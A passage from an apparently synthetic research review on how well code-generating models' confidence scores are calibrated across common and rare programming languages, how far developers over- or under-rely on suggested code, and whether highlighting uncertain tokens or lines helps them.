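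That is very low for Rust, which has plenty of public code. On Rust translations of HumanEval, Wang and colleagues measured a 74% success rate for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, higher than its 70% in Lua. McEval's Rust problems may be harder. Small mistakes can also stop a Rust program from compiling. If a function takes one string type and the test supplies another, every test fails, whereas the same program might run in Lua.

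A faulty harness is another possibility. Campos and colleagues left out the DeepSeek model's LiveCodeBench results because they couldn't reliably extract its code. If extraction also failed in Rust, many programs marked wrong could have been correct. The correction would then have been fitted to the harness's errors, and developers would see scores far too low for the Rust code they receive.

Sorting the failed Rust answers into missing code, compilation errors and failed tests would help settle this, as would calculating Rust's error on MultiPL-E, which uses different problems and a different harness. Campos and colleagues have published the token probabilities and correctness labels for the answers in a dataset called CALIBRI. It covers all the languages in both benchmarks, including Julia and R, so it could also be used to test the effect of rarity much better than the four printed rows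 can.

### Corrections tested on accepted suggestions

A much larger study found almost no benefit from correcting languages separately. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, analysed 24.8 million code completions from the first half of 2025, shown to users of JetBrains programming editors on about 760,000 devices. The suggestions came from Mellum, a JetBrains model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers fitted one Platt curve for all languages and another for each language. (They also surveyed developers about how to display confidence.)

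| | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 11.9 million | 9.5 million | 3.4 million |
| Accepted | 28.1% | 24.3% | 23.4% |
| Calibration error, no correction | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.317 |
| Calibration error, one curve for all | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| Calibration error, separate curves | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.116 |
| Skill, one curve for all | −0.006 | −0.018 | −0.059 |
| Skill, separate curves | −0.022 | −0.005 | −0.065 |

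The raw errors were nearly the same in all three languages. A separate curve for each language helped slightly in Python, hurt in Java and made little difference in Kotlin. No corrected score beat a constant equal to the language's acceptance rate.

This is consistent with the results for Rust. Separate curves can help only if languages differ in how confidence relates to success, and these three hardly differed. All three have plenty of public code, so the study provides little evidence about rare languages.

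The outcome was also different, because a completion counted as a success if the developer accepted it, whether or not it worked. Developers reject correct suggestions when they have something else in mind, and they accept wrong ones that they fix later or never notice are wrong. In a rare language, acceptance could be seriously misleading. A programmer who doesn't know the fictional nimbusdrop might accept `upload_file` as readily as `put`. A score fitted to acceptance would then reflect how plausible the code looks.

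The similarity of the languages seems to explain the small benefit of separate curves better than the way the researchers fitted them does. They fitted the curves to about 20,000 passages from an internal dataset, measuring how closely the code the model filled in resembled the original. They then tested the curves on which suggestions developers accepted, and this difference may have hidden some benefit. But even on the internal data, separate curves helped little. The error fell from 0.034 to 0.031 in Java and from 0.070 to 0.053 in Python, and rose from 0.041 to 0.044 in Kotlin.

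Correcting confidence for each user worked slightly better than correcting it for each language. Koohestani and colleagues updated a curve for each user after new acceptances and rejections, which lowered the average calibration error to 0.066 and raised the skill score to 0.020. The language curves didn't use acceptance data, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Fitting a separate curve to each of a user's projects did harm where there was little activity, with a skill score of −0.040. The same could happen with a rare language, because a curve fitted to too little data can be worse than a shared one.

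### Corrections for similar answers

Grouping answers by language is crude, because a Lua program that sorts a list may have more in common with a Python program that does the same than with a Lua program that calls an obscure library. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software to find the groups. It studies 14 open models on repairing bugs, repairing security flaws and revising code in response to reviewers' comments.

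Local Platt scaling first converts each request and answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compresses the list to 20 numbers and appends the raw confidence score. A clustering program finds dense groups of similar examples in the training data, and each group gets its own Platt curve. A new answer uses the curve of the group that contains its nearest neighbour. If the answer falls outside every group, it gets either the shared curve or no correction, depending on the settings.

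Local scaling outperformed a single curve by more on revisions requested by reviewers than on the two kinds of repair. The revisions covered nine programming languages, and the repairs only JavaScript and TypeScript. Differences between languages may have contributed to the larger gain, but reviewers' comments also vary more than rule violations do. All nine languages are also common. For all three tasks, the best raw score was the lowest token probability in the answer, the same kind of score that Jain and colleagues used for function names.

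The rule for answers outside the groups matters most for rare languages. A few Julia programs among 1,900 training examples may not form a dense group, so new Julia answers would get the shared curve or no correction. New Julia answers could also be grouped with Python programs that do similar work, but this would help only if the model's confidence were equally reliable in both languages.

Spiess and colleagues had earlier found a simpler way to use similar answers. Before asking GPT-3.5 whether a completed line was correct, they showed it five earlier completions, each marked right or wrong. The skill score was −0.29 when the examples were chosen at random and 0.08 when they resembled the new completion. Platt scaling raised the second score to 0.15. This method could also work for a rare library, but only if somebody has already tested similar code that uses it.

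### Whether models are less sure in rare languages

All these corrections would be easier if raw confidence already fell in rare languages. Wang and colleagues assume that it does. CodeChemist, their method for improving code in such languages, samples at several temperatures partly because they expect "flat" token probabilities there, but they don't measure this effect or cite a source for it.

Their results do contain some indirect evidence. Every model wrote ten programs for each HumanEval problem, and the researchers recorded how often there was a clear consensus among them. The table compares Lua with C++.

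| Model | Solved in C++ | Solved in Lua | Consensus in C++ | Consensus in Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.5% | 29.9% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 34.4% | 34.1% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 73.0% | 69.7% | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 77.5% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 83.9% | 78.0% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 74.8% | 54.7% | 40.4% |
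| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.0% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 71.4% |

Every model reached consensus less often in Lua than in C++ or Java. For five of the seven, consensus fell by more than accuracy did. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower in Lua, but its programs reached consensus 25 points less often. A confidence score based on agreement would therefore fall in Lua, perhaps by more than it should. This supports the hypothesis that confidence drops when training data is scarce, at least for one mildly rare language and short problems.

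It doesn't show that token probabilities are flat. A model can split probability between two spellings of the same operation without changing what the program does, and it can give a wrong function name a high probability every time. A direct test would compare the entropy of the tokens that matter, such as function names, in Lua and C++ solutions to the same problems.

CodeChemist also uses disagreement among candidate programs to decide when to use a common language. For a problem in Lua, for example, the model writes ten candidate programs and ten test inputs. If all the candidates produce the same outputs and are built in at most two different ways, the software accepts the majority answer. Otherwise, the model solves the problem ten times in Python. The software runs the Python programs on the test inputs, treats the most common output for each input as the expected one, and picks the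 Lua candidate that matches the most expected outputs.

This raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on contest problems in Lua from 36.5% to 50.5%, although a majority vote among the Lua programs reached 47.3%. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, it raised the rate from 12.3% to 21.8% in R and from 31.1% to 37.3% in Julia. Deciding when to seek help mainly saved computation. In a test with the smallest Qwen model in Lua, always writing the Python programs gave the same success rate as writing them selectively, 57.8%.

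The share of expected outputs that a program reproduces could also serve as a confidence score. Because it would draw on a language the model handles well, it might need less correction in rare languages than token probabilities do. Wang and colleagues use it only to choose between candidates and don't test its calibration. The score would fail when the Python programs share the Lua programs' mistakes. When the smallest Qwen model's Python reference was wrong, its Lua program also failed in 91% of HumanEval cases and 97% of contest cases. The score also can't check calls to a library that has no Python equivalent.

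### An analogy from human languages

Research on human languages suggests one way a model could become overconfident in a rare programming language. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, used data from widely spoken languages to train three small open models to follow instructions. They then asked the models the same multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages.

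In Yoruba, which was absent from the instruction data, the models became more confident but no more accurate. The averages over all languages are more mixed. On the 42-language test, one round of training raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy from 33% to 37%, but also raised its calibration error from 0.05 to 0.32. Llama-3.1-8B gained at most one percentage point in accuracy, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.07. On a second test with 29 languages, accuracy rose for every model, and Mistral-7B's calibration error fell slightly.

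Training with label smoothing largely prevented the problem on the 42-language test. This method takes some of the target probability, here a tenth, from the right answer and spreads it equally over all possible answers, so the model learns not to be 100% confident. It cut Gemma2-2B's calibration error from 0.32 to 0.04 with almost no loss of accuracy, and needed no extra data from rare languages.

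Instruction data for coding assistants may be just as lopsided, with far more Python than Julia. But this is only an analogy, because the models in the study chose from a fixed list of answers, whereas a coding assistant can write a name that doesn't exist, and a compiler or interpreter can reject what it writes. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that instruction tuning made OpenCoder more confident in failing programs, but only in Python. To test the analogy, researchers could give an open code model the same problems in Python, Lua and Julia before and after instruction tuning, and see whether its confidence in wrong programs rises most in the rarer languages.

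## Measuring whether developers rely too much on the code

Even a well-corrected confidence score matters only if it changes which code developers accept. Overreliance means accepting an assistant's code when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure them, a researcher has to know whether each suggestion was correct and what the developer did with it. The table gives made-up results for a developer who saw 100 suggestions in Python and 100 in a rare language.

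| | Python, right | Python, wrong | Rare language, right | Rare language, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 72 | 8 | 36 | 24 |
| Rejected | 8 | 12 | 4 | 36 |

The two rates are

overreliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

underreliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions.

In Python, the developer accepts 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions (40%) and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones (10%). In the rare language, the developer accepts 24 of 60 wrong suggestions and rejects 4 of 40 correct ones, which are the same rates, so the developer is equally careful in both. Yet 10% of the accepted Python code is wrong, compared with 40% in the rare language, because the assistant makes more mistakes there. Those last two figures matter to a company that ships the code, but they don't show whether its developers have become careless.

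Both rates are needed, because a developer can avoid underreliance by accepting everything or overreliance by rejecting everything. Subtracting the share of wrong code accepted from the share of right code accepted (here 90% − 40%, or 50 points) gives a rough measure of how well the developer tells right code from wrong, much as AUROC does for a confidence score. The difference is zero for a developer who accepts code at random.

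Researchers also have to define what counts as accepting a suggestion. Developers often insert code and repair it afterwards, so it's safer to count wrong code as accepted only if the error remains when they submit their work. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which researchers analysed programmers' submissions to judge whether they had adopted an assistant's JavaScript. Earlier studies had mostly asked people what they intended to do.

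### Acceptance rates and survey answers

In the example, the acceptance rate falls from 80% in Python to 60% in the rare language, but this drop is not a sign of caution. A developer who accepted 60% of the rare-language suggestions at random would have the same acceptance rate and an overreliance rate of 60% instead of 40%.

Acceptance also depends on factors unrelated to correctness. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted more in the past, and from older versions of the code editor. The JetBrains acceptance data are a weak measure of reliance for the same reason. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that even if acceptance did measure trust, it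 wouldn't show whether the trust was appropriate.

Surveys measure self-reported trust, but the results depend heavily on the wording. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% have some trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but respondents chose from a different set of answers in 2026.

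| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Someone who trusts only what they can check might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, so comparing the two surveys can't show how much trust has grown.

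According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers use AI mainly to generate code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). The most popular answer matters most for rare languages, because developers can't easily verify code in a language they don't know. The survey probably provides little evidence about that situation.

Survey answers about checking are also hard to interpret, because developers can verify code without reading every line. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify generated code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, while 73.3% said they verify code by running it and looking at the output. Only 26.7% used unit tests.

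In the second survey, 99.1% of respondents said they had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This doesn't show how often developers miss bugs, because someone who had caught 999 errors out of 1,000 would give the same answer as someone who had caught none. Respondents who read code carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), which suggests that careful reading helps, though both measures are self-reported.

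### How well developers judge their own work

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on misplaced confidence. The researchers gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, five programming tasks with security pitfalls. Thirty-three of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the internet. The table shows how many wrote a secure answer.

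| Task | Language | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who trusted it most gave the least secure answers. On the folder task, people with insecure answers reported an average trust of 4.0 on the survey's scale, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers.

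The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. After the researchers adjusted for experience and for the number of statistical tests they had run, none of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant, and the combined difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) discusses this study alongside an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people who used an assistant to write C produced only 10% more security bugs than those who did not.

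Perry and colleagues also didn't measure overreliance as defined here. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each saw different code, and the study compared their finished answers. Some participants who submitted insecure code from the assistant would have written insecure code without it. In the C task, the assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Developers are unlikely to rely on code that is visibly in the wrong language.

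The second well-known experiment concerns speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

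The developers' time forecasts for individual tasks correlated quite well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the assistant's effect, rather like a confidence score that discriminates well but is badly calibrated.

The developers in this trial overrated the assistant, but that is not evidence that they relied on it too much. People often treat the two as the same thing. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Other maintainers then reviewed the work to a high standard.

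The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it.

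It is unclear whether developers still misjudge their speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the survey had no timed tasks to compare this with. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

None of these experiments tested how well people review finished work from a current agent, which may include changes to a dozen files and a reassuring summary. Controlled experiments on this seem scarce, although developers now commonly use assistants this way.

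### Inexperienced developers and inexperienced models

Two kinds of inexperience can meet in a rare language, and studies of beginners capture only one of them.

| | Model has seen a lot of the language | Model has seen little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the language | Web developer writing JavaScript | Physicist maintaining old Fortran code |
| Developer is new to it | Statistician writing JavaScript for the first time | Web developer trying Julia |

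One participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment, who was very weak in JavaScript, explained, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did." That was reasonable in JavaScript because the model was trained on an enormous amount of it. The same reasoning would be much riskier in Julia, and the developer has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

Developers who are new to a language are likely to overrely on AI more, because they are less likely to spot an invented function and take longer to check the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* had built a project with unfamiliar tools and could verify what the project did but not its code. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*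 (2026), software engineering students in group discussions knew that the AI might be wrong but still accepted information they couldn't follow. Some asked the AI to check its own work, without success.

Developers may instead check more when they know they lack expertise. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned engineers at two points in time, found that assistants made them more willing to take on unfamiliar languages, though some stressed that this required active oversight. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often hesitated to trust suggestions without outside confirmation, and described the relationship between familiarity, trust and checking as complex.

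Both expectations could be right, because being cautious is different from being able to spot mistakes. Here are three made-up results.

| | Right code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar language | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Unfamiliar language, no extra caution | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Unfamiliar language, extra caution | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The cautious newcomer accepts much less wrong code than the incautious one but also rejects 40% of the right code, and is no better at telling right code from wrong. A study that reported only overreliance would make caution look like a complete solution. To get better at telling right code from wrong, the newcomer has to learn something about the code, for example by running it or reading the documentation.

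The closest thing to a test in a rare language is a small experiment with Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and a built-in verifier tries to prove that it does. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025) gave 14 master's students two problems each, one with GPT-4.1 and one without. The average grade was 17.4 out of 20 with the model and 9.4 without it. All 14 students passed with the model, but only five passed without it. The students split evenly on whether they trusted the model's answers, and some relied on the verifier to check them.

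Given the high grades, the students probably had few chances to end up accepting a bad answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about overreliance. It does show that help in a niche language can be useful, so underreliance is also a concern. Carreira and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study of students learning the B-method, another formal approach to specifying software. In that study, access to ChatGPT didn't improve the students' work, and those who relied on it less did better. That may be because reliance hurt their work, or because stronger students needed less help.

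None of these studies isolates the effect of a language or library being rare. The Dafny experiment didn't compare Dafny with a common language, and its students were still learning. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a finding that early-career developers accept more suggestions than senior ones, but that concerns the developers' inexperience, not the model's limited training data. Becker and colleagues' trial is closer to the case of the physicist with the Fortran code, because the developers knew a lot about their projects that the assistant lacked. The slowdown was larger on the issues they knew best. But the trial measured time rather than reliance, and unfamiliarity with a project is different from unfamiliarity with a language.

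### Errors that the tools catch

Developers who can't spot an invented function may not need to, because compilers, interpreters and package managers catch some errors even when nobody suspects them.

| Error | What exposes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Package missing from the registry | Package manager | During installation |
| Invented function in Rust | Compiler | Before the program runs |
| Invented function in Python or Lua | Interpreter | When the program reaches that line |
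| Two arguments of the same type in the wrong order | A test of the result | Only if somebody writes one |
| Real function with a different meaning | A test of the result, or someone who knows the library | Perhaps never |
| Insecure use of a real function | A security review, or an attacker | Perhaps never |

An assistant can choose a function that exists but does the wrong thing. In Julia, for example, `sort!(v)` sorts the list `v` itself, while `sort(v)` returns a sorted copy. If an assistant puts `sort(v)` on a line of its own, the program runs without an error but `v` stays unsorted. An experienced Julia programmer would probably notice the missing exclamation mark, but a newcomer used to Python, where `v.sort()` sorts the list itself, might miss it.

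Developers can fix a visible error in code and miss a hidden one. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, one participant received code for signing messages that lacked an import statement. The error message made this clear, so the participant added the import, wrote some tests that passed, and submitted the code, which was still insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes another experiment, in which developers frequently trusted suggestions to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data. Many standard libraries include MD5, and programs that use it run normally.

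Even Dafny's verifier, which checks code against stated requirements, can't tell whether those requirements are the right ones. In Carreira and colleagues' study, students who had the model's help averaged 19.5 out of 20 when the problem supplied the formal requirements, but 15.3 when they had to write them from a description in ordinary language. Without help, the averages were 9.9 and 8.8. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the verifier's limits may explain only part of the gap.

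Tests are also less reassuring if the assistant wrote them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence. Suppose an agent writes code for nimbusdrop and, to avoid uploading real files, tests it against a stand-in for the library. If the agent gives the stand-in an `upload_file` function that the real library lacks, every test will pass, but the program will fail the first time it tries to upload a real file.

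The measured rate of overreliance depends on when researchers record acceptance. If they record it as soon as the developer inserts a suggestion, an invented Rust function counts as overreliance even though the compiler will reject it seconds later. If they wait until the developer submits the work, most of the remaining errors will be ones that no tool reports. Researchers should record acceptance at both points and give separate rates for errors that tools report and errors that they don't.

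### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could separate the two kinds of inexperience by recruiting R programmers who don't know JavaScript and JavaScript programmers who don't know R. Both groups would review suggestions in both languages. R suits this experiment because it is scarce in public code but has many expert users. The effect of familiarity would be the advantage each group has in its own language, and any general difference in ability between the groups would cancel out.

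The effect of the model's exposure is harder to isolate, because R and JavaScript differ in more than rarity. Adding a second pair of languages would help. A cleaner method would be to take two copies of an open model, give one extra training in R, and use R code from both, so that only the model's exposure to the language differs.

The researchers would select the suggestions in advance from real model output so that the same share, say 40%, is wrong in every condition. Otherwise, developers would see more errors in R and might become suspicious for that reason alone. With the error rate fixed, the model's exposure can affect developers only through the kind of mistakes it makes and how convincing they look. Half of the wrong suggestions could use an invented function and half a real function that doesn't do what the code assumes, with separate results for each. The suggestions should not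 display the model's confidence, because that would also influence whether developers accept them.

Each developer might review ten suggestions per language. For every one, the researchers would record:

- the developer's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that the code is right, before running anything and again at the end
- how long the developer spent checking, and whether that meant reading, running the code or looking up documentation
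- whether the developer accepted the code at first, and whether any error remained in the submitted version

The researchers could use the estimates to score the developers' own calibration with the same measures they use for a model. Participants should be free to run the code, as they would be at work, and should earn more for correct submissions and less for slow ones. If time didn't affect their pay, they would probably check the code more carefully than usual.

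If developers spend longer checking code in the unfamiliar language and catch as many errors as the experts do, then knowing their limits protects them. If they check for longer and report less confidence but still miss the errors, they need better information, because more caution would only make them reject good code. The most worrying result would be high confidence and little checking, especially if this were as common in R as in JavaScript, because developers would be trusting the model just as much in a language where it was trained on little code as in one where it was trained on a lot.

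The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 40% to 60%, it would need about 94 wrong suggestions per condition if all the decisions were independent. But each person's decisions are correlated, because some people are more trusting than others. If each person sees four wrong suggestions in each language and the correlation is 0.2, the number rises to about 150, which takes 38 people per group, or 76 in total. Testing whether unfamiliarity does more harm in R than in JavaScript means comparing two differences, which would take about twice as many people for an effect of the same size.

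## Showing developers how uncertain the code is

Developers who can't recognise an invented function might still check it if the assistant showed them which part of its code was doubtful. For this to work, the display has to mark the right code in a form developers understand, and it can't appear so often that they stop reading it.

### What current assistants display

Current assistants seem to show developers almost nothing about the model's confidence. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the settings of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Cursor. Developers can choose a model, write standing instructions and limit which files the assistant uses, but none of the reviewed settings displays a confidence score.

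The researchers, who work at JetBrains, also asked 56 experienced developers about 33 possible settings. Forty-nine said it would be at least moderately useful to see confidence or quality scores, but only 11 said their tools offered this. The figures were the same for a setting that hides suggestions below a minimum confidence. Demand may be lower among developers in general, because the few who replied to JetBrains' 3,000 invitations probably care more than most about settings.

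*TokenScope* (2026) presents a research tool that displays the model's uncertainty and alternatives at each token and links them to the program's structure.

### Highlighting doubtful tokens

OpenAI's web page for trying out its models once had an option to highlight tokens by probability. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran what seems to be the first test of whether such highlights help. They recruited 30 programmers from one large American technology company. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI completion tool.

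Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from code written by Codex that contained errors. The tasks were to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, to write a number in base 7, and to find the most common word in a text, ignoring a list of banned words. Everyone saw the same code, but with different highlights. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. The researchers randomised the order and which task had which highlights.

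To find the tokens that programmers were likely to edit, the researchers had asked nine other people to correct Codex's code, six per task. The researchers then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of code (205 and 203 characters).

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
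| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Programmers who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, but not quite significantly faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). The differences in unit tests passed could be due to chance.

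The edit-based highlights affected which tokens people changed. Without highlights, programmers changed about 47% of the tokens that would have been marked, compared with 65% when the marks were visible. For low-probability tokens, the figure rose only from 23% to 26%.

This was close to a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on the edits that makers of coding assistants already record. A rare language would have few such records, and they would not include errors that programmers don't notice, so the tool would learn to leave a function that the assistant invented unmarked if nobody edited it.

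Several programmers also took unhighlighted code to be correct, but highlights can't mark code that is missing. In the base-7 task, deleting the one highlighted character made the code pass every test but left a special case unhandled. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with this mistake, as did three of ten with probability-based highlights and two of eleven with none, so the highlights didn't clearly cause it. Among the programmers who made the mistake, those with edit-based highlights submitted their code soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for those with probability-based highlights and 7.5 for those with none.

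### Why low probability often marks a name

A model can often choose freely between names, as it can between `<-` and `=` in R. In the line `storage = nimbusdrop.Client()`, the variable could just as well be called `client`, `drop` or `uploader`. If the model gives each of the four names a probability of 0.25, a tool with the study's threshold highlights `storage`, even though the name is harmless. If the next line calls the invented function `upload_file` and the model gave that name a probability of 0.95, the tool doesn't highlight it.

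In the experiment's base-7 task, the probability-based highlights also fell on correct words such as `class`, `if` and `return`, where a new piece of code could begin in several ways. One participant said there were so many highlights that they were noise.

The highlights also missed obvious errors. Codex answered the prime-factor task essentially in Ruby, although the task called for Python. The highlights did not mark the Ruby keyword `end` or the uncapitalised `true` and `false`, all of which are wrong in Python. Once a program has started in Ruby, `end` is very likely to follow. This is only one program, but it shows that a model can use another language's syntax with high confidence.

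### Marking what differs between samples

*R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) looks for doubtful code by comparing 31 sampled completions. It shows the developer the most probable one and treats every sample as code the developer might have wanted. It then marks the parts of the displayed completion that the developer would probably have to change.

In a simplified version of the method, each token gets one of two labels, SURE or UNSURE. A SURE token earns 1 point if the developer keeps it and loses 1 if the developer deletes it. An UNSURE token earns only 0.7, because the developer spends time checking it, but loses only 0.3, because the warning makes the error easier to fix. If a share *q* of the samples contains the token, the average scores are

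SURE: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

UNSURE: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3.

SURE has the higher score when *q* is above 0.7. If 20 of the 31 samples call `upload_file` and 11 call `put`, the share for `upload_file` is 0.65, so the method marks it UNSURE. The full method keeps the marks aligned with the program's syntax and adds a penalty for every separate edit, so it can't label each token separately. Instead, it searches for the set of marks with the best average score across all the samples.

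Johnson and colleagues tested the method on 45,000 examples in Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python, treating the original programmer's code as what the developer wanted. They used an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed edits, to measure how well the marks predicted edits. The method scored 72 out of 100, and the best token-probability threshold scored 64. These edits include harmless differences, such as a different variable name, so the method doesn't fully solve the problem of free choices.

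The method took between one second and one minute per suggestion, which is slow for completions that appear as a developer types. It also assumes that the model is well calibrated. If all 31 samples call `upload_file`, the method marks the call SURE, whether or not it is correct. Johnson and colleagues didn't test whether the marks helped developers.

A coding assistant can use the same calculation to end a suggestion before the doubtful part. This might suit a rare library, since the developer would get the familiar set-up code with the uncertain call left blank.

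### A probability for each line

Another option is to give each line its own calibrated probability of being right. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, from December 2025, compares several ways to do this. The researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt 1,775 Python problems, including 200 from real GitHub projects. GPT-4o solved 46% and Qwen 34%.

When a program failed its tests, the researchers used two stronger models to search for the smallest change that would make it pass. They labelled the changed tokens as wrong, along with any line containing one. If neither model could repair the program, the researchers compared it with a reference solution, or left it out if none existed. This produced 1,368 labelled programs from GPT-4o and 1,355 from Qwen.

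To measure agreement among samples, the researchers generated one program at temperature zero and five more at 0.8. The confidence for each token in the first program was the share of the other five that kept it, and a line's confidence was the average over its tokens. The probes used the activations of a smaller open model processing the same code, so they didn't require access to GPT-4o's activations. The table shows the results for lines written by GPT-4o.

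| Source of confidence | Skill before Platt scaling | Skill after | AUROC | Skill after, real projects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Stated confidence for each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Probe, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.05 |

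The probes were best overall, but they lost most of their skill in the last column, for which the researchers trained them only on the other problem sets. Pooling easy and hard problem sets may also have raised the overall figures, just as pooling languages can. On real projects, only agreement among samples was clearly useful.

The labels for individual lines are rough. On average, the repairs replaced 46% of the tokens in the LiveCodeBench programs, so many of the lines labeled wrong may have been acceptable parts of a program that the stronger model rewrote.

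The study used only Python problems, so it doesn't test transfer between programming languages. The researchers also tried a probe trained on code on ordinary text, where it separated correct answers from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.72. It was overconfident until they rescaled it, after which its skill was 0.07. The weak results on unfamiliar Python projects are a more relevant warning for anyone moving a probe from Python to Julia. Agreement among samples is easier to try in a rare language because it needs only enough labelled answers for the scaling.

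### Lines, blocks or whole answers

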